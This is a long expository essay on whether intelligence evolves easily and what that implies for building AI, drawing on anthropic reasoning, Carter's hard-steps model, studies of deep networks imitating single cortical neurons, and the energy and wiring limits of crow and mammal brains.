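One success in twelve flasks is enough to give a rough idea of the odds, but one technological species on one planet isn't, because of a selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom examined. In one hypothesis they compare, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life; in the other, it evolves on one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Under either hypothesis, anyone asking the question lives on a planet where such intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on ours can't favour either.

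Abilities outside the human line of descent, by contrast, can be evidence of how likely they were to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats use to hunt in the dark. Humans could have evolved even if echolocation had not. If one hypothesis implies that echolocation evolves on every planet like ours and another implies that it evolves on 1 per cent of them, finding it on Earth favours the first by 100 to 1.

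Crows and octopuses can serve the same purpose as the bats. They are better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves than chimpanzees are, even though chimpanzees resemble us more. Chimpanzees may owe much of their intelligence to an ancestor they share with us, and our ancestors had to be on the way to intelligence for anyone to be asking this question.

This reasoning relies on the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, that your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses on which there are many observers. Shulman and Bostrom use an example to show how the two differ. God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of rooms 1 to 10.

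- With self-sampling alone, heads and tails start out equally likely. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so your room number favours heads by 100 to 1.
- With self-indication added, tails starts out 100 times as likely because it creates 100 times as many people. Your room number then brings the odds back to even.

Applied to evolution, self-indication multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because there would then be that many more observers like us. No fossil or experiment could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling a biological question with almost no biological evidence. Another awkward consequence is that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many people like them must become certain of it. Evidence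 from animals such as crows matters mainly to people who reject self-indication for such reasons.

### Hard steps

The timing of our appearance may also be evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. Nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star, so the typical time needed to evolve intelligence could be much shorter than 10 billion years, about the same or much longer. If it were much shorter, Carter reasoned, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it were about the same, that would be a strange coincidence. If it were much longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would tend to produce it late, which is what we see.

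Carter put the delay down to a small number of hard steps. A step is hard if it is essential and, in the words of Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose a step takes τ years on average and only t years are available, where t is much smaller than τ. Its chance of happening in time is about t/τ. If n such steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all is about

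P(t) ≈ tⁿ / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

The formula divides by n! because the steps must happen in one particular order. Two steps that take 100 billion years each on average have a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 / 2, or 1 in 200, of both happening in that order within 10 billion years. Carter used the tⁿ term, which makes the chance rise steeply with time.

So among planets that succeed before some deadline T, the share that succeed by an earlier time t is (t/T)ⁿ for n hard steps. With a deadline of 10 billion years and humans arriving at 5 billion, this share is a half for one step, a quarter for two and only 3 per cent for five. Carter therefore first estimated one or two steps. Later climate models gave an earlier deadline, because the brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable for land plants in 1 to 1.9 billion years. With T at 5.5 billion years and t at 4.5 billion, the share for five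 steps is (4.5/5.5)⁵, or 37 per cent, so our arrival no longer looks suspiciously early if there were five steps.

The model also predicts when the steps should have happened. On a planet that succeeds, hard steps fall like points scattered at random along the available time, however hard each one is. Five of them should divide 5.5 billion years into six stretches averaging about 0.9 billion. The table compares this with the five candidates that researchers most often propose:

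| Step | Average date in the model (billion years ago) | Evidence (billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.6 | by about 3.7 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 2.7 | before about 2.2 |
| Complex cells with a nucleus | 1.8 | between 2.5 and 1.0 |
| Animals | 0.8 | before 0.54 |
| Humans | about now | now |

Mills and colleagues put the average gap between the actual steps at 0.84 billion years, which is close to the prediction. The match is less impressive than it looks, because some of the dates are very uncertain and the people who proposed these steps already knew roughly when they had happened. Even a perfect match couldn't show how hard any step was, since the spacing would be much the same whether a step had a chance of one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

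Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. People call these events improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for that. Other examples may have died out. The ancestors of plants and most algae acquired their photosynthetic machinery by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three species of photosynthetic *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know about them. It may also be that the first lineage to succeed occupies the niche and keeps others out.

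Mills and colleagues argue that human intelligence appeared late because the air was not breathable earlier. They estimate from the highest permanent settlements that humans need at least 53 per cent of today's oxygen. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so Earth could not have supported us for the first 91 per cent of its history. They don't claim to have refuted Carter, and their alternative also requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely. But it removes Carter's main reason for believing in hard steps, which was that he could think of nothing else that might have delayed us.

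Most of this dispute doesn't matter for AI. The first four steps in the table were complete before brains existed, and engineers don't need to repeat steps such as photosynthesis to build a computer. They don't need to repeat the origin of life either, however unlikely it was. The same applies to the origin of the genetic code, one of the two hard steps Carter first proposed. The other, which he called "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", would matter a great deal, but it falls in the gap between crows and humans, where convergence provides no evidence.

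### From evolution to engineering

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that people often confuse. One, the old argument from difficulty, is that engineers should soon be able to produce intelligence because blind evolution did. The other is that engineers could produce it by simulating evolution on a fast enough computer.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. The world's animals, mostly insects, have roughly 10²⁵ neurons between them at any time. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per second. Running a billion years of evolution in one year would then take 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹, or 10³⁷, calculations per second. Simpler or more detailed neuron models give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. A designer could use much less computation by selecting only for intelligence,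 whereas evolution also had to select for things like resistance to parasites. But they couldn't say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

AI developers instead trained networks by gradient descent, largely on human writing, so the figure is an estimate for a method they didn't need. The argument from difficulty still holds, because it doesn't depend on the method used.

Both arguments depend on the premise that intelligence wasn't hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom support it with convergence, but they have two reservations. The common ancestor of octopuses and humans may have had some obscure feature that was essential to intelligence and very unlikely to evolve. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins and control genes that the common ancestor already had. Crow intelligence might also be a dead end, like the methods of a chess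 program, which can't be extended to much besides chess. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that convergence rules out many of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, and so should raise our confidence in human-level AI, but that intelligence could still have been exceedingly hard to evolve. That seems right. The reservation about dead ends is perhaps more serious, since it applies to the step to human-level intelligence, for which there is only one example.

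If Conway Morris is right, though, and intelligence was bound to appear, then a long series of small improvements leads to it, with no step so improbable that a planet full of animals would miss it. This would be good news for anyone hoping to reach intelligence by training, which also works by small improvements. But any particular training run could still fail, since most lineages never became clever. A successful run might also pass through different stages and produce something that doesn't think like a crow or a person.

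If Gould is right instead, engineers have less to worry about than it might seem. Citrate use took 31,500 generations to appear in Lenski's flasks, where the bacteria lived on glucose. When other microbiologists grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food, it evolved the ability repeatedly and far sooner, through equivalent mutations. People who train networks can likewise choose what to reward, and they can restart from a saved copy when a run goes wrong.

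Blount and colleagues also made a citrate user without evolving one, by inserting many copies of the rearranged DNA into the original ancestor. The ancestor had never produced a citrate user in trillions of attempts. With the inserted DNA it grew on citrate, but poorly, because it lacked the earlier mutations that had prepared the successful line. A designer can directly build something that evolution reached by luck, but may still have to supply some of what the earlier evolution provided.

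## One cortical neuron imitated by a deep network

Crows, apes and octopuses all inherited the neuron from a common ancestor, so comparing them can't show whether complex cognition needs cells like theirs. The units of an artificial network are much simpler than neurons. If a neuron could do something that no group of simple units can do, artificial networks would face a limit that no animal faces. But if a group of units can do the same work, the difference is in how much computation is needed, which depends on how many units it takes to match one neuron.

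### What a single unit can't compute

An artificial unit applies its rule f to the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, so each input changes the total by the same amount whatever the other inputs are doing. A unit like this can compute AND, which is 1 when both inputs are 1, and OR, which is 1 when at least one of them is. It can't compute "exclusive or", or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Suppose the unit fires when its total is above zero. XOR would then require all of these:

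- b ≤ 0, so that the unit stays silent without input
- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, so that either input alone makes it fire
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so that both together don't

Adding the two conditions in the middle line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above zero, which contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works.

Three units are enough to compute XOR, however. Let unit A compute x₁ + x₂ and unit B compute x₁ + x₂ − 1, with negative totals set to zero, and let unit C compute A − 2B. With one input on, C gives 1 − 0 = 1, and with both on it gives 2 − 2 = 0. The earliest artificial networks had no middle layer for A and B, so they couldn't compute XOR, as *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* recounts. For decades XOR has been the standard example of a task for a network rather than a single cell.

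### Dendrites and NMDA receptors

Pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the mammalian neocortex. Each has thousands of synapses on its dendrites, the branches that lead to the cell body. *Local processors* recounts that neuroscientists traditionally saw dendrites as passive cables. On that view, signals add up on their way to the cell body, and those from farther away fade more, so the total is close to a weighted sum.

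Dendrites turned out to be more active than that, and much of the activity depends on the NMDA receptor, a channel in the synapse that responds to voltage as well as to chemical signals. It works like this:

1. A pulse reaches a synapse, and the sending neuron releases the chemical glutamate.
2. Glutamate opens channels called AMPA receptors. Positive charge flows in and raises the voltage of the dendrite slightly.
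3. Glutamate also binds to the NMDA receptors, but at the neuron's resting voltage magnesium ions plug most of them.
4. If enough neighbouring synapses are active, the voltage rises far enough to drive the magnesium out. Charge then flows through the NMDA receptors too, which raises the voltage and unplugs more of them.
5. This can run away into a spike that is confined to one branch, whether or not the neuron as a whole fires.

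The share of the NMDA current that gets through at voltage V is approximately

B = 1 / (1 + e^(−γV) × [Mg] / 3.57)

where [Mg] is the concentration of magnesium and γ sets how steeply the plug responds to voltage. With the values that Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use for human cells, B is about 1 per cent at a resting voltage of −75 millivolts, 14 per cent at −40 and 43 per cent at −20. The effect of a synapse therefore depends on what its neighbours are doing, which is exactly what a weighted sum leaves out.

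A large neuron can support many NMDA spikes at once. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) review simulations in which a human cell supported about 25 independent NMDA spikes and a rat cell 14. They note that it is uncertain whether all human neurons have them. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found in 2003 that predicting a pyramidal neuron's output required a network of at least two layers, with the branches as the hidden layer and the cell body as the output unit.

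### XOR in a human dendrite

Human dendrites also produce calcium spikes that get smaller as the input gets stronger. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found these spikes in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. They put one electrode on a neuron's cell body and another on a dendrite, and injected current. A spike at the cell body has the same size however strong the input is, but the dendritic spikes were largest when the input only just reached the threshold. On their fitted curve, an input about a quarter above the threshold roughly halves the spike.

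A single branch of a dendrite can compute XOR, which takes three artificial units, if its spikes are largest at moderate input. Gidon and colleagues simulated a neuron with such spikes and placed two groups of 25 synapses on the same part of a dendrite. Either group alone set off a large spike, but the two together made the input too strong and the spike shrank.

The XOR result comes from the simulation, and the study did not observe a living dendrite combining two natural inputs. In 20 of 37 recorded cells, the spikes stayed local and never made the cell body fire. In a similar simulation by Li and colleagues, the effect persisted when the inputs arrived at scattered times, whether the synapses were close together or far apart, but collapsed when the inputs all arrived at the same moment. According to ECN Berlin, Matthew Larkum, who co-wrote the study, cautioned that almost nothing was known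 about these dendrites in other species, so human dendrites might be unusually complex or rodent dendrites unusually simple.

### How many layers is a neuron worth?

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure the complexity of a whole neuron by training artificial networks to copy it. They used a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, fed it random input through synapses all over its dendrites, and recorded its response. They then trained a network to predict from the same input, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire.

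The first test used the simplest standard model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when it crosses a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit copied it almost perfectly. The realistic cell was much harder to copy. Ordinary networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, never fit it well. A temporal convolutional network, which slides the same learned filters along a stretch of recent input, did. It had seven layers of 128 filters, or 896 units if each filter counts as one. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, this network scored the firing one higher 99.1 per cent of the time.

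The version published in 2021 under the same title reports that the network needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, one hidden layer was enough. Most of the depth was therefore needed to model the interactions between neighbouring synapses that these receptors produce.

The number of layers needed to imitate a cortical neuron, five to eight, depends on the type of network used to imitate it as well as on the cell. A convolutional network has no running memory, so at every millisecond it has to work out the cell's state afresh from the recent input. A neuron carries its state forward in voltages and chemical concentrations that fade at different speeds. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes an artificial neuron that works more like this. It has a set of memory units, each fading at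 its own rate, and a small network that updates them from the new input and their present values. In one variant, the neuron first adds up the input from groups of neighbouring synapses, roughly as a dendritic branch would. About 20 memory units were enough to copy the rat cell closely.

The table shows how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, each type of network needed to reach the accuracy that Beniaguev and colleagues had set as good enough. The last column multiplies that count by 16 billion, roughly the number of neurons in the human cerebral cortex, as if every one were the kind of neuron the networks imitated.

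| Copier | Parameters for one cell | Parameters for 16 billion cells |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | about 160,000 trillion |
| LSTM, an older type of network with memory | 266,000 | about 4,300 trillion |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 | about 850 trillion |
| The same, with branches | 8,000 | about 130 trillion |

The estimate for the cortex falls by a factor of more than a thousand when a better network is used to imitate the same cell, and a still better network might lower it again. Anyone who compares a brain with a language model by counting neurons against units, or synapses against weights, is therefore relying on a conversion that is uncertain by at least this much. The smallest imitation has 8,000 parameters, only about six times the 1,279 that one plain artificial unit would need to take the simulated cell's 1,278 inputs.

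### Human and rat cells

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a study that *PNAS* published in July 2026 under a different title, turned the method round. They didn't look for a network good enough to copy each cell. They trained the same small convolutional network, with three layers, on every cell and measured how well it did. If A is the probability that the network ranks a millisecond with a spike above one without, their complexity index is

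index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − A)) / 2

which is 0 when A is 0.999 and 1 when A is 0.9. They applied it to simulations of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22, and the values for single cells on Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the study's data page, don't overlap at all. The lowest human score is 0.31 and the highest rat score 0.25.

The gap looks smaller when the index is converted to an error rate. An index of 0.38 means that the network ranks about 0.6 per cent of pairs wrongly, and 0.22 means about 0.3 per cent. A three-layer network made about twice as many errors on the human cells, but it still ranked more than 99 per cent of pairs correctly for both species.

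The total surface area of a cell's dendrites was the best single predictor of its score. Synapses also contributed to the difference between the species, because human NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage than rat ones and human synapses carry more current. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the difference shrank but didn't disappear. The simulated dendrites had no voltage-gated calcium channels, so the scores don't reflect the spikes that Gidon and colleagues discovered, and including those spikes could widen the gap.

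In the university's announcement, *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, Steigman (2026) writes that human neurons can perform more complex computations than "those of other mammals", but the study compared them only with rat neurons. It included no birds, which would be more relevant to the convergence argument. If a crow's neurons scored no higher than a rat's, complex cells would look unnecessary for planning and tool use, while scores as high as human ones would make it more plausible that such cells are necessary.

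### Recordings that look simple

All these measurements come from simulated cells, mostly under random input. Recordings from living animals suggest that neurons may behave much more simply in practice. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, tested how well an additive model predicts a neuron's activity from the activity of others:

P(neuron is active) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

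Here each x is 1 if another neuron is active in the same short time window and 0 if it isn't, and σ is a curve that converts any total into a probability. This is an artificial unit with a particular choice of f.

Lynn's program starts with no inputs, adds the neuron that most reduces the uncertainty about the target, and repeats this until the model correctly predicts how often the target is active together with every other recorded neuron. The measure of success is the share of the target's entropy, its total uncertainty in bits, that the finished model removes. For the median neuron the results were:

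| Recording | Neurons recorded | Inputs needed | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 214 | over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, viewing natural images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
| Whole brain of the roundworm *C. elegans* | 128 | 5 | 62% |

An additive model handles AND and OR well but explains none of an XOR, so the high figures mean that mouse neurons rarely behaved like an XOR of the neurons in the model. Lynn fitted the hippocampus models only to pairs, but they also predicted 99.85 per cent of the three-way patterns tested. The remaining uncertainty, including the 38 per cent in the worm, could come from interactions between inputs, delayed effects or noise.

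These results don't flatly contradict the simulations. Random input can push a cell through its whole range, while an animal's everyday activity may use only a part of that range where inputs add almost linearly. The timescales also differ. Lynn used 30-millisecond windows for the hippocampus, while the deep network had to predict the simulated cell's spikes to the millisecond.

### Six synapses and a coarse ruler

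Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, raises a deeper objection, which is that a neuron can look additive because of the way researchers measure it. The title refers to the fact that a coastline gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. Dehghani's main example is an imaginary neuron with six synapses, three on each of two branches. Each synapse is on or off at random, and

P(neuron fires) = 0.06 + 0.40 × (x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆)

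A branch contributes only when all three of its synapses are on. Three observers now study this neuron with different equipment.

All six synapses are visible. An additive model captures 55.0 per cent of the information they carry about firing, and the rest is in their combinations.

Another receives only a total for each branch. The branch saturates at 2, so two active synapses give the same total as three. Four patterns give a total of 2, but only one of them has all three synapses on. That pattern raises the chance of firing by 0.40, so a total of 2 raises it by 0.40 × ¼, or 0.10, on average. The interaction between three inputs has become an ordinary effect of one, and the additive model captures 96.1 per cent of the available information.

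The last observer sees only the average of the two branches, as an electrode in the cell body might. The additive model now necessarily captures 100 per cent, because a single variable has nothing to interact with.

| What the observer sees | Information about firing (bits) | Share of it that is additive | Share of the neuron's total uncertainty that the additive model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
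| Six synapses | 0.157 | 55.0% | 13.6% |
| Two branches | 0.029 | 96.1% | 4.3% |
| Cell body | 0.024 | 100% | 3.7% |

The neuron does not change, but it appears simpler because the coarser equipment loses 85 per cent of the information, including nearly everything about the interactions.

The example is a weaker answer to Lynn than it looks, though. Lynn's figures belong in the last column of the table, where coarser measurement lowers the number. Losing information can't by itself produce a model that removes 90 per cent of a neuron's total uncertainty. Dehghani explicitly states this difference and doesn't offer the numbers as a model of Lynn's recordings.

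A shorter example in the same paper is a bigger problem for Lynn's interpretation. In terms of neurons, neuron 1 is active 97 per cent of the time when neurons 2 and 3 match (both active or both silent), and only 3 per cent of the time when they differ. Neither neuron 2 nor neuron 3 alone gives any information about neuron 1, so an additive model explains nothing. But if the observer also records a signal that is on whenever 2 and 3 match, the additive model explains 82 per cent of the uncertainty about neuron 1 (0.823 of 1 bit). In a real cortex, a neighbour that receives similar inputs and has already combined them could provide such a signal. Lynn's program picks the neurons that predict the target best, whether or not they connect to it, so it would tend to pick that neighbour. High predictability therefore shows that the population as a whole has an additive description, but not what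 any one cell computes from its own synapses.

### More units or better ones

If complex units are useful, engineers can build them. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks of Expressive Leaky Memory neurons and studied how best to allocate a fixed number of parameters. They could separately vary the number of units, the complexity of each unit and the number of its connections. The tasks included predicting the next character in Wikipedia text and adding two spoken digits.

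Adding units improved performance when everything else stayed the same, and so did making each unit more complex. When the total number of parameters was fixed, networks of very many simple units and networks of a few complex ones both did worse than networks between those extremes. For one parameter total on the Wikipedia task, the best network had 512 units with 15 memory units each. With four times as many parameters, it was best to increase both numbers, to 1,024 units with 25 memory units each.

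They explain this with a formula for the useful information in a layer of N units:

I = ½ × [log₂(1 + s/1^β) + log₂(1 + s/2^β) + … + log₂(1 + s/N^β)]

Here s is the strength of a unit's signal relative to its noise, and it grows as the unit becomes more complex. The terms shrink along the row because each extra unit partly repeats what the others already carry, and β sets the amount of repetition. Suppose β is 1, a unit with signal strength s uses s parameters plus 20 for its connections, and there are 1,000 parameters in total. Then 20 units with s = 30 carry about 23 bits. Using 40 units with s = 5 gives only about 10 bits because each unit is too noisy, and using 4 units with s = 230 gives about 13 because there are too few units.

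An intermediate balance between the number of units and their size also worked best when the researchers counted computing time or the number of calculations instead of parameters. Early tests on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, showed a similar trade-off between the number and size of components. However, the main experiments used only one kind of unit, and a parameter in a computer doesn't require the same resources as a synapse in an animal.

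Complexity inside a unit can also substitute for good wiring between units. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, compared networks in which each unit received a band of neighbouring sound frequencies with networks in which each unit's inputs were chosen at random. The orderly wiring made networks of simple units better at recognising spoken digits, but the advantage disappeared with the most complex units.

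### Do complex cells set a limit?

Neurons would set a limit on artificial networks only if they computed something that simple units couldn't, or that would take more units than anyone could build. The first possibility is ruled out for any cell that turns a finite set of on-or-off inputs into a yes or a no. A network can reproduce such a cell with one hidden unit to detect each input pattern that should produce a yes, and one output unit that fires if any hidden unit does. This scheme uses two hidden units for XOR.

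That argument doesn't limit how large the imitating network must be. A cell with 1,278 inputs has 2¹²⁷⁸ possible input patterns, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and most conceivable functions of so many inputs can't be computed by a small network. A neuron that computed one of those functions would be a serious obstacle, but the copying experiments show that the simulated rat cell doesn't. A few thousand parameters reproduce it well, and the copy is made of sums, simple rules and fading memories, all of which ordinary artificial units can provide. If imitating one neuron takes m units, then imitating a brain of N neurons takes about m × N, so the number of units grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Lynn's results, taken at face value, would put m close to 1. Lynn and Dehghani therefore disagree about the size of m, and both positions are consistent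 with the claim that imitation is possible.

The best objection is that the copies imitate simulations, which leave out much of what living cells do, including how their synapses change as an animal learns. Small errors might also build up when thousands of copies feed into one another, and none of these studies has wired copies together to compare them with the original circuit. More realistic cells could raise m, but they would set a limit only if they raised it without end. So far, a better-designed network has reduced the number of parameters needed to copy the same cell from 10 million to 8,000.

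The complexity of single neurons weakens the claim of ease more. Before any clever animal evolved, each neuron already had working branches, memories and local spikes. Training has to build the equivalent out of simple units, so the small number of neurons in a crow's head doesn't show that a network with the same number of units could plan like a crow. The copies also weaken the claim of likeness. The convolutional network and the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron predict the same cell about equally well, but the convolutional network recomputes everything from the recent past, while the ELM neuron keeps about 20 fading memories. If two such different mechanisms can imitate a single neuron, similar behaviour in a crow and a network is weak evidence that they work alike inside.

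## The crow's brain and its limits of energy, weight and wiring

An animal has to supply its neurons with energy and carry their weight, and a bird has to fly with that weight. Crows and apes both face limits on energy, weight and wiring, so these limits could explain why some features of clever brains evolved more than once. An artificial network that doesn't face the same limits might not develop those features.

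### Neurons per gram

Brain size predicts ability reasonably well among close relatives but badly between distant ones. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) describes a test of self-control in which an animal learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The tube is then replaced with a transparent one, and the animal has to resist reaching straight for the food through the wall. Among ten species of bird, those with bigger brains did better. But ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than 25 times as large, and jackdaws did better than capuchin monkeys, whose brains are more than 12 times as large.

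Neuron counts explain part of this. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons by isotropic fractionation, which turns brain tissue into an even mixture of cell nuclei so that the total can be estimated from a small sample. Chappell reports that parrots and songbirds, including crows, had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. According to Scientific American, a macaw's 20-gram brain has as many neurons as a squirrel monkey's 30-gram brain. Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cortex. Güntürkün and colleagues give the share as 78 per cent in songbirds, 62 per cent in parrots and 19 per cent in primates.

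Even so, a raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium and a chimpanzee 7.4 billion. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that associative neurons, which link sensing to action, matter most. Crows have roughly as many of these as a chimpanzee has neurons in its prefrontal cortex, though they admit that this comparison favors the crow, because mammals also have associative neurons elsewhere. A high count can also be misleading. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) points out that pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than twice as many as humans.

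Chappell attributes the dense packing to the need to keep weight down for flight. If every dimension of a neuron halves, its weight falls to an eighth, its surface to a quarter and the distances within it to a half. Eight small neurons therefore weigh as much as one large one but have twice its surface in total. The energy needed to send a pulse along an uninsulated fibre is proportional to the fibre's surface, so smaller cells allow more neurons for the same weight but, other things being equal, use more energy.

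Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, estimated that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40 per cent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. A mammal brain with twice as many neurons therefore seems to need roughly twice as much glucose.

Kaya von Eugen and colleagues found that pigeon brains use 27.29 micromoles of glucose per 100 grams per minute, as Benke reports in *Bird Neurons Use Three Times Less Glucose Than Mammalian Neurons*. That is 1.86 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles per neuron per minute, about a third of the mammalian figure. Nobody has checked whether raven neurons use as little glucose, but if they do, the 1.2 billion in a raven's pallium run on roughly a tenth of a watt, compared with three tenths at the mammalian rate.

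Nobody knows exactly how bird neurons use so much less glucose than mammalian neurons. Technology Networks' *Bird Neurons Use Three Times Less Glucose Than Mammalian Neurons* reports that the researchers suggest a combination of small cells, high body temperature and the layout of the bird brain. Another possibility is that bird neurons fire less often, which would save energy without reducing the energy used per signal.

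### How many spikes the budget allows

When a neuron fires, charged atoms cross its membrane, and molecular pumps then have to move them back. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. They also work when the neuron is silent, because the membrane leaks. If a neuron has E molecules of ATP per second for pumping, needs R of them just to stay ready and spends c on each spike, its average firing rate can't exceed

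f = (E − R) / c

David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated this energy use for rodents in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). They attributed 47 per cent of the energy used for signalling to the spikes themselves, 34 per cent to the spikes' effects on the receiving cells, and 13 per cent to keeping cells ready to signal. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) adapted the analysis to humans, whose neurons have longer fibres and more synapses. The rodent figures in the table come from *ATP usage on signaling in rodents*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database. The human figures are derived from Lennie's totals.

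| Billions of ATP molecules | Rodent neuron | Human neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Available per second (E) | 3.29 | 1.49 |
| Staying ready, per second (R) | 0.44 | 1.14 |
| One spike (c) | 0.71 | 2.2 |
| Spikes per second (f) | 4 | 0.16 |

The two columns run in opposite directions. Attwell and Laughlin assumed 4 spikes per second and calculated the energy required. That came to 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of neocortex per minute, as BioNumbers' *Specific energy usage in neocortex* records, which is a little below the 33 to 50 that BioNumbers' *Brain energy usage* gives for actual consumption. Lennie started from actual consumption:

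1. Human cortex uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, and each molecule of glucose yields about 30 of ATP.
2. For 475 grams of cortex, that makes 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP per minute.
3. About half of this, 1.7 × 10²¹, goes to the pumps.
4. Keeping the neurons and their supporting cells ready takes 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes.
5. Shared among 19 billion neurons at 2.2 billion molecules per spike, the remainder pays for 0.16 spikes per second each, or one spike every six seconds.

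The answer is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to errors in either. Lennie therefore also tried fairly extreme values that all lowered the energy needed per spike, and the rate rose only to 0.94 spikes per second. The brain has little room to use more energy. It already takes 20 per cent of the body's energy while making up 2 per cent of its weight, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025). By Lennie's estimate, an average of 13 spikes per second across the cortex would use more energy than the whole body normally does.

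Yet single neurons in monkeys performing tasks can fire a hundred times a second, at least briefly. The energy budget allows this only if most other neurons are nearly silent. Lennie treats 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, as a strong signal. Dividing the average rate of 0.16 spikes per second by 50 shows that 1 in 312 cortical neurons can send such a signal at once.

Sparse activity is also an efficient way to carry information. Suppose that a silent neuron costs 1 unit of energy, that an active one costs 100 units more and that a fraction p of the neurons is active. A neuron then carries at most

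H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, at an average cost of 1 + 100p units.

| Share active | Bits per neuron | Energy per neuron | Bits per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 2 | 0.040 |
| 3% | 0.19 | 4 | 0.049 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 11 | 0.043 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 51 | 0.020 |

Neurons carry the most information when half of them are active, but they carry the most per unit of energy when about 3 per cent are active, which is also the figure Lennie takes from earlier work by William Levy and Robert Baxter. The cortex doesn't have enough energy to keep even 3 per cent of all its neurons active at once, so only about a tenth of it could reach that level at any moment. Lennie suggests that this is one reason animals have selective attention, because something has to direct a fixed supply of energy to whichever region needs it.

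### Wires, delays and modules

If every neuron in a brain connected to every other, N neurons would need N × (N − 1) connections, or 999,000 for a thousand neurons. If the thousand are split into ten groups of 100, and each neuron connects only to the others in its group, they need 99,000 connections. These can be short because the members of a group can sit side by side. A few long links between groups are enough to keep any neuron within a few steps of any other. This arrangement is called a small-world network.

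Long fibres take up a lot of space in large brains. Mammals bundle them into white matter, which lies beneath the grey matter that holds most of the cortex's neurons and synapses. Across 59 mammalian species, the volume of white matter grows as the volume of grey matter to the power 1.23, a result that Werbos and Wack take from earlier anatomical work. A species with twice as much grey matter as another therefore has about 2.3 times as much white matter. The volume of white matter is less than 7 per cent of that of grey matter in the smallest insect-eating mammals and approaches 80 per cent in whales and elephants.

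When the number of neurons doubles, white matter roughly quadruples in rodents but only slightly more than doubles in primates. This is partly because a smaller fraction of neurons has long-range connections in larger primate brains than in smaller ones.

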